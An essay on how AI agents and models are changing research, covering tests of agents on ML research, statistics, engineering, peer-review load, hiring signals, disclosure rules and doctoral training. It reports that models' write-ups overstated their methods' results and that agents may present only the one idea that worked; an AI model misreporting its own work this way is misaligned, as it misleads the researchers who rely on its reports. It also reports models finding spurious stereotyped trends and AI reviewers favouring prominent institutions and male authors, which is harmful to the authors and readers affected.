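Two studies tested agents on larger pieces of machine learning research. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, asked in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently found. The two models in the main comparison had never seen the human method, so they couldn't recall it. They spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

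A model could verify its new method by training with it and measuring the improvement, but the models lacked a good idea to test, as did OpenAI's agents on the five Millennium problems they failed to solve. The resources needed for each experiment also limited the models to far fewer attempts than a system can make with Lean. Two newer models came closer but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their better results are little evidence of an ability to invent one.

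The models' write-ups overstated how well their methods worked. Epoch could correct this because it had the scores, but most research has no such score.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole studies. They gave the agents two research questions from unpublished work and had the original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the judges rejected both results. The design is good because the answers weren't in the literature and the judges knew the questions better than anyone else. But two cases are very few, the judges had their own answers in mind, and the study came out in July, several model releases before the end of the year.

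These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because an agent that can write the code, start the training run and watch it for faults saves a researcher a great deal of time, even if the researcher has to supply the idea and reject a poor conclusion. There is good evidence that agents speed up execution. There is little evidence that they can also supply the ideas, and most of it comes from the companies. If they can't, the compounding process will be limited by the slower work that researchers still have to do.

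### Statistics: what a theorem takes for granted

Much of academic statistics is mathematics. A statistician proposes a method, states assumptions about the data and proves that the method works if they hold. AI has quickly become better at this work. In February 2026, Loh used GPT-5.3 to help with a lemma, a small result used to prove a larger one. It treated a convex function as concave and "proved" the opposite of the inequality she wanted. After several rounds, it still helped her reach a proof that might otherwise have taken a week. By her account, GPT-5.5 had made it easy by May to generate sophisticated and rigorous theoretical papers in days, and by July GPT-5.6 had reduced this to hours or minutes.

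Such papers consist of statements of the form "if these assumptions hold, this method works". Lean can check the whole statement, but not whether the assumptions hold for a particular set of hospital records.

The difference matters even for the simplest estimate. Suppose half of a population supports a policy, but supporters are more likely to answer surveys, so 55% of respondents are in favour. With a million respondents, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 54.9% to 55.1%, which excludes the true value of 50%. The theorem behind the formula is correct, but it assumes a random sample, which this survey didn't have. A larger sample with the same bias would only make the interval narrower.

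*"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records a town hall at the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings, a large annual conference. Xihong Lin of Harvard said there that bias matters much more than variance in big data. Her example was polygenic risk scores, which combine many genetic variants to predict disease. Researchers had carried out 86% of the underlying studies in European populations. The scores were about half as accurate for Asian populations as for Europeans, and about a quarter as accurate for African populations. Testing the scores only on more Europeans would not have revealed this difference.

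In that case a better test exists, because a researcher can collect data from other populations. Sometimes no test of the available data is enough. Suppose 60% of people respond to an income survey, and their average income is $50,000. If nonrespondents earn the same on average, the overall average is $50,000. If they earn 20% more, it is $54,000. The survey data are identical in both cases, so no program that uses only those data can verify either assumption. A statistician has to argue from other knowledge, such as tax records or experience of who refuses to answer.

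People can't certify the assumption either. They can only give better or worse reasons for it, and a model may learn to give good reasons too. Without a quick verifier, developers should find it harder to train models to do this and to show that they have improved. That doesn't mean the judgment will always require a person, and Rakhlin warns in the interview against assuming that it will.

### A hundred analyses of nothing

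Data analysis also involves many small choices, such as which cases to leave out, how to group ages, and which variables to adjust for. Statisticians call these choices forking paths. *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* (2024), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, notes that analysts automated parts of their workflow for years before language models arrived. Agents make it very easy to follow every path.

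Suppose that the data are pure noise and that an agent runs 100 independent analyses. It calls a result significant at the 5% level, which means that each analysis has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The probability of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

or about 99%. On average there will be five such results, and even 14 analyses are enough for a better than even chance of one. If the agent reports only the most striking result, its code will run without errors and every number in the paper will be reproducible.

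Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the probability is lower in practice. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of analyses. For 100 analyses, the threshold becomes 0.05%, and the chance of any false alarm is again about 5%. The correction works only if the reader knows how many analyses were run. People forget or leave out the ones that failed, so agents could improve on human habits if someone published a log of every analysis the agents ran.

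Models may not need many attempts to find a pattern in noise. *Thoughts on AI in academia* describes an experiment in which the researcher took 1,000 abstracts from two genetics journals and randomly assigned them authors from different genders and ethnic groups, so any link between authors and topics was accidental. The researcher then asked a variety of models for trends in the data. The essay reports that every model found some relationship between demographic group and topic, and that more than half reported a gender stereotype.

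The models did better when the researcher asked for a statistical analysis. They generally noted that the associations weren't significant, though they often added that some were "trending towards significance". A competent user would have asked for the analysis from the start, but the experiment still shows that a plausible account is weak evidence if nobody checks it against how the data were produced.

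Using AI-generated data adds another choice of this kind. A model can produce more data points from a small survey or a few satellite images, but an analyst who treats them as real may get a very wrong answer. The statistician Xuming He said in a lecture in spring 2026 that analysts must compare the model's predictions with real observations and correct for the bias. WashU's *Xuming He predicts an inevitable union between AI and statistics* reports his view that this "cannot be done automatically", because the bias differs from one setting to the next. Parts of the comparison are routine calculations, but deciding whether the observed cases resemble the unobserved ones is harder.

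At the town hall, Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took a much less protective view. He said that few of the assumptions in statistical theory hold in real applications, and suggested that a method can earn trust by working repeatedly. He asked whether he would need to present the equations of fluid dynamics after pouring a glass of water safely 100 times. David Donoho, an eminent Stanford statistician, called practically every point Xing made "solid gold".

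Xing's standard would let the loop cover a good deal of statistics, since a program can compare predictions with outcomes. But the standard has limits. A pourer who spills 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of pouring 100 glasses without a spill, so that record rules out only failure rates above roughly 3%, and only for similar glasses. Many important questions are also about what would happen if somebody acted differently, such as if a hospital stopped using a drug. Until the hospital does so, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction.

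Loh describes the town hall as "somewhat outdated", and its account of what AI can do certainly is, since the panel met two years before GPT-5.6. The remarks about data have aged better, because they concern how people select a sample or measure an outcome. They also suggest that if a model can prove a theorem in an afternoon, most of the field's remaining effort will go into finding out whether the theorem applies. The number theorist Ken Ono told Loh that some applied sciences can't be "solved" by AI and that theorists could move into them. Loh accepts that such fields exist, but writes that her own attempts at applied work have always led her back to theory.

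### Engineering: simulation and physical tests

Engineers have long used both fast and slow verifiers. A simulation can test a design in seconds, but it simplifies friction, wear, turbulence or the behaviour of materials. A physical test includes all of these, but it takes longer and sometimes destroys the prototype.

Fast simulation can save a lot of time in robotics. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained walking controllers for humanoid robots by running thousands of simulated robots in parallel on a single graphics card. Even if each simulated robot moved no faster than a real one, a thousand of them would gather more than ten days of practice in those 15 minutes, without damaging any hardware. The researchers varied the simulated physics, made the ground uneven and pushed the robots, so that a controller that worked in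 only one exact version of the simulation would fail. This reduces false acceptances by the simulation, which is an imperfect verifier, but the final test was still on real robots.

When physical tests are slow, a more accurate simulation can save much more time than a faster one. Suppose the simulation is the verifier from the first example, which passes all the good designs and 5% of the bad ones, and that 2% of designs are good. At a second per design, it reduces 1,000 designs to 69 in about 17 minutes. If a physical test takes a month and the laboratory can run two at once, testing the 69 takes almost three years, and 20 of them work. A faster simulation would save at most 17 minutes. One that passed only 1% of bad designs would cut the list to about 30 and the testing to 15 months. To benefit from AI, an engineering department may therefore gain more from better physical data, which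 make the simulation more accurate, than from more candidate designs.

Physical tests aren't always slow. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes an experiment in which Claude worked on a set of tasks with a robot. People with access to a model were about twice as effective as people without it, and took 181 minutes over the whole set. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one of the tasks in under ten minutes. It failed to return a ball to its starting position after hitting it, which people had also struggled with. The results of tasks like these are visible within seconds, so an agent can try, look and try again, much as it does with Lean's error messages. Clark's company makes the model, but success on these tasks can be observed directly.

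The hard cases are slow to check for reasons that computing can't remove. Metal fatigue develops over many cycles of load, and a coating has to survive real winters. Rare failures take even longer to check. By the same reasoning as for the glasses of water, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a device fails less than once in 1,000 uses. That takes 50 hours at one test a minute, but more than eight years at one a day.

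### Where the bottleneck moves

If AI speeds up the production of ideas more than it speeds up testing, untested ideas should pile up. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

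The scientists estimated the hours saved themselves, and people are poor at guessing how long a task would have taken without a tool. Two of the three organizations behind the survey belong to a company that sells AI. That could have influenced the questions about time saved, but it gives no obvious reason to exaggerate the backlog.

Science can speed up even while the backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory's scientists think of ten hypotheses a month and test them all. With AI they think of twenty and, because AI also helps with the testing, they test twelve. They now do 20% more experiments, and after a year they have 96 hypotheses waiting. If they choose the most promising twelve each month, what they learn may increase by much more than 20%. If they choose badly, or let a model that favours its own proposals choose, they may learn less than they used to. The survey can't distinguish these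 cases because its questions were about the size of the backlog, not the results of the experiments.

Mathematics has a milder version of the same problem. On the day OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts, it also revised fourteen others, and The Rundown AI reports further corrections later in the month. Those manuscripts were already public, so some of the checking fell to whoever read them.

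## What a finished paper still shows about its author

Most readers of a paper want to know whether its result is right. A hiring committee also wants to know how good the author is, and it can learn very little about that from a proof that passes Lean. Rakhlin says in the interview with Koperniak that, in more and more fields, a polished paper is weaker evidence of its author's expertise than it used to be.

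Papers worked as signals because they were hard to write. The blog essay *AI is driving the cost of polish* gives the example of a well-crafted figure early in a paper. Such a figure gave reviewers some reason to expect sound methods, because authors who took great care over one part usually took care over the rest. A careless author can now use AI to make a figure that looks just as good.

### The signal in numbers

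Bayes' rule shows how much weaker the signal could become. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 300 people apply for a post and that 20% of them are experts. Before AI, 80% of the experts and 10% of the others could produce a polished paper. The probability that an applicant with such a paper was an expert was

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67

With AI, 90% of the experts and 60% of the others can produce one, and the probability becomes

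0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

A committee that ignored the paper would put every applicant at 20%. The paper used to raise that to 67% but now raises it only to 27%.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with a polished paper | 48 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Others with a polished paper | 24 of 240 | 144 of 240 |
| Chance that an applicant with a paper is an expert | 67% | 27% |
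| Chance that an applicant without one is an expert | 5% | 6% |

In the last row, applicants without a paper look about as weak as they did before, so everyone still has to write one, even though it helps them far less.

Writing more papers doesn't help an applicant much. An expert used to be eight times as likely as a non-expert to produce a polished paper, and is now only 1.5 times as likely. If each paper were independent evidence of expertise, about five would now be as convincing as one used to be. But someone who can get one paper out of an AI model can probably get five, so five would be less convincing than that.

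*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) reaches a similar result with a game-theoretic model of the market for research assistants who hope to become PhD students. When everyone gets more productive, the assistants can end up worse off, because more strong applications compete for the same number of places and each one is worth less. In the invented example, if the committee interviews ten of the applicants with papers, each one's chance of an interview falls from 14% to 5%.

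AI can also strengthen a signal. According to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, whether it does depends on how closely the boost people get from AI correlates with their expertise. Suppose 40% of experts and 10% of others could write a certain kind of paper before AI, and 90% and 15% can now. The probability that someone who writes such a paper is an expert then rises from 50% to 60%. This could happen with a tool that only experts know how to steer. Rakhlin's claim therefore holds for the papers that AI has put within reach of non-experts. There may already be many of these in mathematics. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, writes that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good PhD thesis in a few weeks.

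### More papers and a shortage of reviewers

Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026 and generating almost 9,000 support tickets that month, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026).

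On 1 October arXiv introduced a stopgap limit of two papers a month. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, not its other authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. It is too early to tell whether the limit works.

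Journals face the same surge. ScholarOne, which many of them use to handle manuscripts, received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7% more than in 2024. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) gives the previous year's growth as 17%, apparently also for the first quarter. If so, growth slowed considerably later in 2025, and it may do so again. Hansen and Dahl both work for Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne and sells software to overloaded publishers.

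Editors on the platform now reject 2.49 manuscripts without review for every one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022. This suggests many of the extra manuscripts are weak, but an editor who runs out of reviewers will also turn away good ones. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026), a computational biologist describes getting a rejection letter in which the journal said it didn't have the capacity to consider the paper.

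ScholarOne's pool of reviewers has grown by 54% since 2018 and invitations to review have more than doubled, but reviewers now accept only 22% of invitations, down from 43%, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). If invitations had exactly doubled, editors would now get 44 reviews from 200 invitations, compared with 43 from 100 in 2018.

Submissions have grown fastest in machine learning. ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, received 19,525 submissions for 2026, 68% more than for 2025, while its list of reviewers grew by 18% (ICLR, 2026). 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of more than four each. ICLR accepted a smaller share of papers than in 2025 but 1,653 more in total, so even an accepted paper is now less rare. AI-written text can't explain all of this growth, because interest in machine learning has also risen. Submissions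 to NeurIPS, a rival conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

About 20% of the 2026 submissions to ICLR had no author among the conference's reviewers. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most one paper with no author qualified to review. It will reject papers over this limit at random. The rule reduces reviewers' workload, but an unknown researcher with two good papers and no qualified co-author can submit only one.

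### Does good prose still go with good work?

By September 2024, AI had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics papers, according to Liang, Manning and Zou (2025), who analyzed shifts in word frequency across more than 1.1 million papers. These estimates are old, and they include text by authors who did all the research themselves and used AI only to correct their English.

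*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good prose still goes with good work. The researchers had a model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and used the differences in wording to detect AI use in later abstracts. After first using AI, authors posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who didn't use it, depending on the preprint server.

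The researchers then measured how complex the writing was, based on the length of sentences and words. Among papers without detected AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024.

The study doesn't establish cause, and the detector misses authors who heavily edit what a model writes, so the AI group probably contains too many careless ones. The study measured quality by peer review, so although prose had become a poor guide, reviewers could still recognize weak papers from the rest of their content. But the data stop in June 2024, and reviewers may find this much harder with the models of late 2026.

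More recent data come from the management journal Organization Science, where an editorial task force analysed 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review* reports that submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared, and that papers with heavier AI use tended to have more jargon and weaker prose and were rejected more often.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for larger changes in the vocabulary, topic diversity and structure of papers, and found that the effect of language models on research as a whole remains limited. This is compatible with Rakhlin's claim, because the average paper needn't change if non-experts learn to write papers that look exactly like those of experts.

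None of these studies measured authors' expertise, so the fall from 67% to 27% remains an illustration. Universities still seem to reward output. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes research in which scientists who use AI publish more, are cited more and get promoted faster. These are associations, and ambitious people may simply have adopted AI earlier.

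### Five kinds of work that may deserve more credit

Rakhlin doesn't explain in the interview how a committee would judge the five kinds of work he lists, or say whether AI can easily produce them too.

Good questions are easiest to recognize years later, once other people have used the answers, but a committee that must decide sooner can examine the reasons for asking them. For example, the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that we learn little about real fluids from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, because the flow it constructs is highly unphysical and most probably unstable. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth for all time outside a suitably defined exceptional set of starting conditions. Another expert can assess that reasoning before anyone has the answer. AI can list a hundred questions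 in a minute, with plausible reasons for each, so a committee should give no credit for a list. The committee can ask why the applicant chose one question and dropped the others.

Replication is simpler to judge, since somebody has already stated the claim. The committee can check whether the applicant fixed the method in advance and collected new data. Agents can rerun published code on published data for very little money, but recruiting 500 new patients is still expensive. Critical work sometimes needs insight as well. *Position* (2025), which proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track at machine learning conferences, describes a 2022 response by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues to a method for protecting privacy. They showed that the method did no better than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the supporting proof was stronger than the conclusion. Lean would accept such a proof.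 The proposed track would give committees a refereed record of this kind of work.

A model can now draft in minutes a competent literature survey that used to take a student months, so synthesis needs a higher standard. Klainerman compares Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois, two mathematicians of the early nineteenth century. Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of degree five or higher. Galois related the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his framework transformed algebra, while Abel's original proof is largely forgotten. A committee could ask what a synthesis lets other researchers do that they couldn't do before. Committees will still make mistakes, as Galois's contemporaries did when they rejected his work.

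A negative result is informative only if the study could have found something. Suppose an effect has a 50% chance of being real and a test gives false alarms 5% of the time. If the test detects real effects 80% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance that the effect is real to 17%. If it detects them only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 46%. The committee can therefore ask for the detection rate. With AI, failures take very little effort to produce. An agent can fail to prove a theorem 200 times overnight, which may only show that the agent wasn't good enough.

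For shared datasets, committees can look at the documentation, the corrections and who has used the data. AI can clean and label data, but it can also invent a convincing dataset about patients who don't exist, so applicants should be able to show where their data came from, for example with instrument logs. Measurements from real patients or machines are still expensive, although robots may eventually change that.

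### Why "whatever AI can't do" is a poor standard

AI can imitate at least part of each of these, and a department might want to reward only what AI can't imitate. Rakhlin warns in the interview against defining valuable work this way. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us* comes close to this when it predicts a higher value for good theory and for "original data collection that AI still cannot do".

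Such a standard would have to change with every new model, probably several times before an assistant professor came up for tenure. A mathematics department that decided in February 2026 to reward only research-level proofs would have had some evidence for that choice, since commercial models were then doing poorly on the ten questions set by mathematicians. By October it would have needed a new standard, and an assistant professor hired under the old one would have spent those months on work that no longer counted.

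The definition also wrongly equates value with difficulty for AI. A vaccine is just as useful if AI designed it, and nobody should get tenure for a pointless task just because AI does it badly. If AI learned to replicate experiments, science would still need the replications, and somebody would still have to decide which ones to run and whether to believe the results.

### One hiring file

In the interview, Rakhlin would rather judge researchers by what they contributed and can answer for. He doesn't describe a procedure, so the following case is invented.

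A statistician applies for an assistant professorship with fourteen papers, eleven of them from the past eighteen months. The hiring committee asks her to choose three and write a page on each about what she did, what AI did and how she checked it. The committee then questions her for an hour.

Her first paper gives a confidence interval for average income when some people refuse to answer a survey. A model wrote the proof and Lean checked it. After spending a month with the staff who ran the survey, she chose the assumption about the people who refuse. When a committee member asks what happens if refusals depend on income itself, she points to the lemma that fails and sketches a wider interval that would still be valid. The committee gives her full credit, although she wrote none of the proof.

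In her second paper, AI agents compared forecasting methods on hospital data. The committee asks how many comparisons the agents ran and why the analysis leaves out 31 hospitals, and she would have to ask the model. The results may well be right, but she can't vouch for them, so the paper earns her no credit.

The third paper, which the committee rates highest, is a failed attempt to replicate a well-known finding on blood pressure, with measurements from 1,900 new patients. AI wrote the code. She worked out with nurses why two clinics recorded systematically higher values, and she published a correction when another group found a mistake in the data.

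Suppose that 70% of experts and 15% of other applicants would pass the interview. An applicant with a polished paper who passes then has a 64% chance of being an expert, close to the 67% that the paper alone used to give. One who fails has a 12% chance.

Interviewing every applicant with a polished paper would take too long. In the earlier example, 198 of the 300 applicants have one, and an hour with each would take a committee of three almost 600 person-hours. If the committee picks ten of them at random, it will interview fewer than three experts on average, compared with nearly seven before AI. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that evaluators who can't rely on the writing may fall back on the reputation of authors and institutions. AI screening could make this worse. Powdthavee tested models as reviewers of economics papers and found that they favoured prominent institutions, male authors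 and renowned economists, and struggled to distinguish high-quality AI-generated papers from genuine top-tier ones. A short, supervised written task on a changed assumption might be a fairer filter, but someone would have to design and mark it.

Promotion committees have more evidence, because they can see how a person handled errors over six years and can ask outside experts about specific decisions. Funders have less because the result doesn't exist yet, but they could ask applicants to say who will verify the work and how much time that will take.

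### What disclosure rules ask for

Existing rules require less than this. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors told authors to disclose their use of AI, and said AI can't be an author because it can't be responsible for a work's accuracy. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) reports that the Committee on Publication Ethics made undisclosed AI use a ground for retraction in August 2025. In November 2026 more than 100 university presses in 26 countries signed a charter to keep human judgment central to the use of AI in publishing.

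Since December 2023, the US National Science Foundation has encouraged applicants to state how they used generative AI in a proposal. In 2025, the National Institutes of Health announced that it would not count applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. It also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year.

Journals ask which tool the authors used and for what, and hold the authors responsible for everything they sign. The statistician could have filed the same accurate disclosure for all three papers. Rakhlin's test requires somebody to find out whether a person can answer for the work. The National Institutes of Health rule is stricter than his test in one way, because it counts heavy use of AI against an application no matter how well the applicant understands the proposal. In Binz et al. (2025), a set of perspectives on AI in science, one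 group of contributors stresses transparent attribution, as journals do, and another wants humans to remain responsible for deciding the direction of science.

Few authors seem to disclose AI use. Blake cites an analysis that found explicit disclosures in about 0.1% of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Not all use has to be disclosed, but the true share of papers with AI assistance is certainly far higher. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) reports that within two months he received three manuscripts to review that he judged largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required disclosure, but in each case the authors had disclosed nothing or too little. He told the editors, who did nothing. He relied on his own ability to recognize AI prose, so he may have been wrong about some of the manuscripts. Even so, honest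 authors have little reason to disclose AI use if doing so makes reviewers suspicious and nobody pursues those who don't.

### Can anyone verify a contribution?

Authors who don't report their AI use on a form can also exaggerate their own part in a statement to a hiring committee. A model can write that statement and answers to the obvious questions. *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* points out that AI can also generate critiques, rationales and plausible defences, and that most standardized tasks can become another signal to imitate. It recommends testing how people respond to changed assumptions, contradictory evidence and failed replications.

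This is a fairly good answer, because the committee can test whether the applicant understands the work now without having to reconstruct who typed what. Somebody might pass after preparing with a model for a week, but by then they would have learned a good deal about the paper. The old system didn't reliably show who contributed what, either. Turner notes that in computational biology people customarily become authors for providing only samples or funding.

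A live examination favors fluent English speakers. Kusumegi and colleagues found some of the largest gains in output, up to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time. A polished paper used to be partly a sign of fluent English. An hour of rapid questions in English could put these researchers at a disadvantage again, so committees would do well to send some questions in advance or accept written answers.

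The origin of an idea is much harder to establish. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that it is very difficult to tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or reused someone's work without attribution, because outsiders can't see the training data or the full transcript. An honest applicant may therefore present another person's idea as new. Intellectual responsibility would oblige her to search the literature, though she may not find the source, and to correct the record if someone later identifies the originator.

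### Credit for ideas and for the first proof

Mathematicians traditionally give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever first proves it completely. Klainerman fears this will make people reluctant to share ideas, because someone who hears one in a lecture could use AI to finish the proof before the idea's originator has time to.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mathematician who keeps an idea secret has a 50% chance of completing the proof. Discussing it openly would raise her chance to 70%, as long as no rival finishes first. Before AI, a rival finishes first 10% of the time if she shares the idea, so she has a 63% chance of getting the credit (0.9 × 0.7). With AI, a rival finishes first half the time, and her chance falls to 35%. She is now more likely to get the credit if she keeps quiet, even though the theorem would probably be proved sooner if she talked.

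The Navier–Stokes dispute shows some of the strain. According to Klainerman, Buckmaster credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind the programme he and Alpöge pursued. He also describes pressure to release their results before they had time to make the AI-generated proofs readable. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin warns that fear of companies using publicly shared ideas threatens the culture of open exchange. Confidential access to models would protect what researchers type into them, but not what they say in lectures.

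A committee can change the incentive by crediting contributions. If the originator of an idea gets 40% of the credit when a rival completes the proof, her expected credit from sharing is 55% (0.35 + 0.5 × 0.4), and sharing is again in her interest. Klainerman calls for measures of success that recognize broad intellectual contributions, and Loh wants statisticians to move from competition to collaboration. Dated preprints and recorded lectures would help establish who said what first.

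Such a rule would also encourage people to post hundreds of vague ideas, many of them written by AI, hoping that one turns out to matter. Credit should therefore depend on whether the later proof used the idea. Buckmaster knew whose ideas he had built on, so he could say so. If an agent wrote the proof, its user may not know whose ideas it used, and the originator can't find out as long as training data stay closed.

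## What doctoral students lose and gain when AI does the routine work

A department that wants to hire people who can answer for their results also has to train such people. In the interview with Koperniak, Rakhlin calls training a harder problem than academic credit. He compares intellectual ability to muscle, which develops through exercise. Students used to get that exercise from routine calculations, code, failed approaches and small discoveries, because projects couldn't advance without them.

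A student who delegates this formative work to an agent can attempt a more ambitious project, but may be less able to judge the result. Rakhlin wants departments to separate formative work from unnecessary friction, though he doesn't explain in the interview how to tell them apart.

In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Koberda (2026) calls delegating a task to a machine productive if it removes drudgery without undermining the competence on which judgment depends. He calls it premature if doing the task would have helped build that competence. Delegating the same task can therefore be premature for a second-year student and productive for her adviser. Koberda worries because almost anyone can get a sophisticated argument out of a model, while finding a subtle error in it may take years of training.

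A practical test, then, is whether the student would notice if the AI's output were wrong. Anyone can see that a figure label is in the wrong place, but someone who has never derived a similar formula will probably overlook a missing factor of 2.

### One second-year project, task by task

This test can be applied to the project Schwartz describes in *Vibe physics*. Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation in December 2025. He chose the kind of problem he gives to second-year students, with established methods and a clear endpoint. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations break down at one kink in its distribution, and the aim was to correct the prediction there.

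Schwartz used only text prompts and edited no files himself. Claude worked from a plan of 102 tasks, and the paper took two weeks and 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that he and a student would have needed one to two years. He says that such grunt work is one of the main ways graduate students learn, and that he was glad to hand it over.

He did not sort the tasks by their value for teaching, but his account is detailed enough to do so:

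| Task | What happened with Claude | What a student could learn | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling an old simulation program | It worked quickly | Very little physics | Agent |
| Scaling the simulated data to match the theory | Claude struggled with factors of 2 | How a wrong convention distorts a result | Student first, then agent |
| Deriving the central formula | Claude copied one from a different physical system | Which assumptions the formula needs | Student |
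| Drawing the uncertainty band | Claude dropped one source of uncertainty and smoothed the curve | How far to trust the prediction | Student decides what to include, agent draws |
| Running standard cross-checks | Claude didn't know which ones to run | How to catch one's own errors | Student first, then agent |
| Writing the paper | The first draft read like notes | Where the argument has gaps | Student |
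| Moving labels in figures | Easy to direct | Nothing about physics | Agent |

Several tasks teach a student a lot the first time but have become drudgery by the fifth. Schwartz says that a student who didn't know how to do the cross-checks might take two weeks on each, while Claude took about five minutes once he had told it what to do. At that rate, a student whose project needs five cross-checks would spend ten weeks doing them all by hand. If she did one by hand and gave the other four to an agent, she would spend two weeks and twenty minutes and still learn what a cross-check is supposed to reveal. She would then have about eight weeks for a harder question.

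Failed approaches are harder to classify, because nobody plans them. An agent may try thirty ideas overnight and present only the one that worked. The student then learns that this idea works but not why the obvious ones fail, which is often what she needs to know for the next problem. An adviser could ask her to read the log and explain three of the failures. That would teach her some of what she missed, though probably less than she would learn by spending a month on a wrong idea of her own.

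Claude Opus 4.5 is a year old, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a student would still learn the same things from doing the work.

### How much students can gain

AI can save doctoral students a lot of time. *Thoughts on AI in academia* describes a researcher who gave Codex and Claude nine projects from PhD rotations, the short trial projects that students do before choosing an adviser. The essay reports that every output would have been impressive from a student after one or two months of full-time work. None was particularly creative, though, and the models tended to choose simple estimators over more demanding ones. A student could start from such an output and spend that time finding out whether a better estimator is worth the extra work.

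The economist Matthew Gentzkow told doctoral students at Stanford that there had never been a more exciting time to be in their position, though he acknowledged that many were anxious. In *Today's World Needs Social Scientists*, he disclaims any special expertise in predicting the future. Among established researchers, the MIT mathematician John Urschel combined his own insight with AI tools to solve problems about matrices that had stumped others for decades, according to *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026).

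But Schwartz and Urschel learned their subjects before these tools existed, so their success doesn't show that a beginner would gain as much. An, Baumer and colleagues teach statistics, computer science and related subjects at liberal arts colleges. In *Generative AI hasn't changed learning*, they see an emerging consensus that generative AI helps experts but doesn't similarly help novices become experts. They think it does harm when students use it to get answers instead of to refine their understanding.

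Novices may not realize this. Urschel says that people who don't struggle with material on their own "can get the impression of learning without actually learning".

### Experiments on learning with AI

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics problems with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4. Another used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers. A control group had only the usual course materials. On the practice problems, the chat group scored 48% higher than the control group, and the hint group scored 127% higher.

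Then everyone took an exam without AI. Compared with the control group, the chat group scored 17% lower and the hint group did about as well. Students in the chat group did not think they had learned less, much as Urschel would have predicted.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. On a later quiz, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The assisted group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

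The assisted developers who learned well tended to ask for explanations, while the weaker ones let the assistant write the code. However, the researchers didn't assign these habits at random, so people who learn quickly may already ask better questions.

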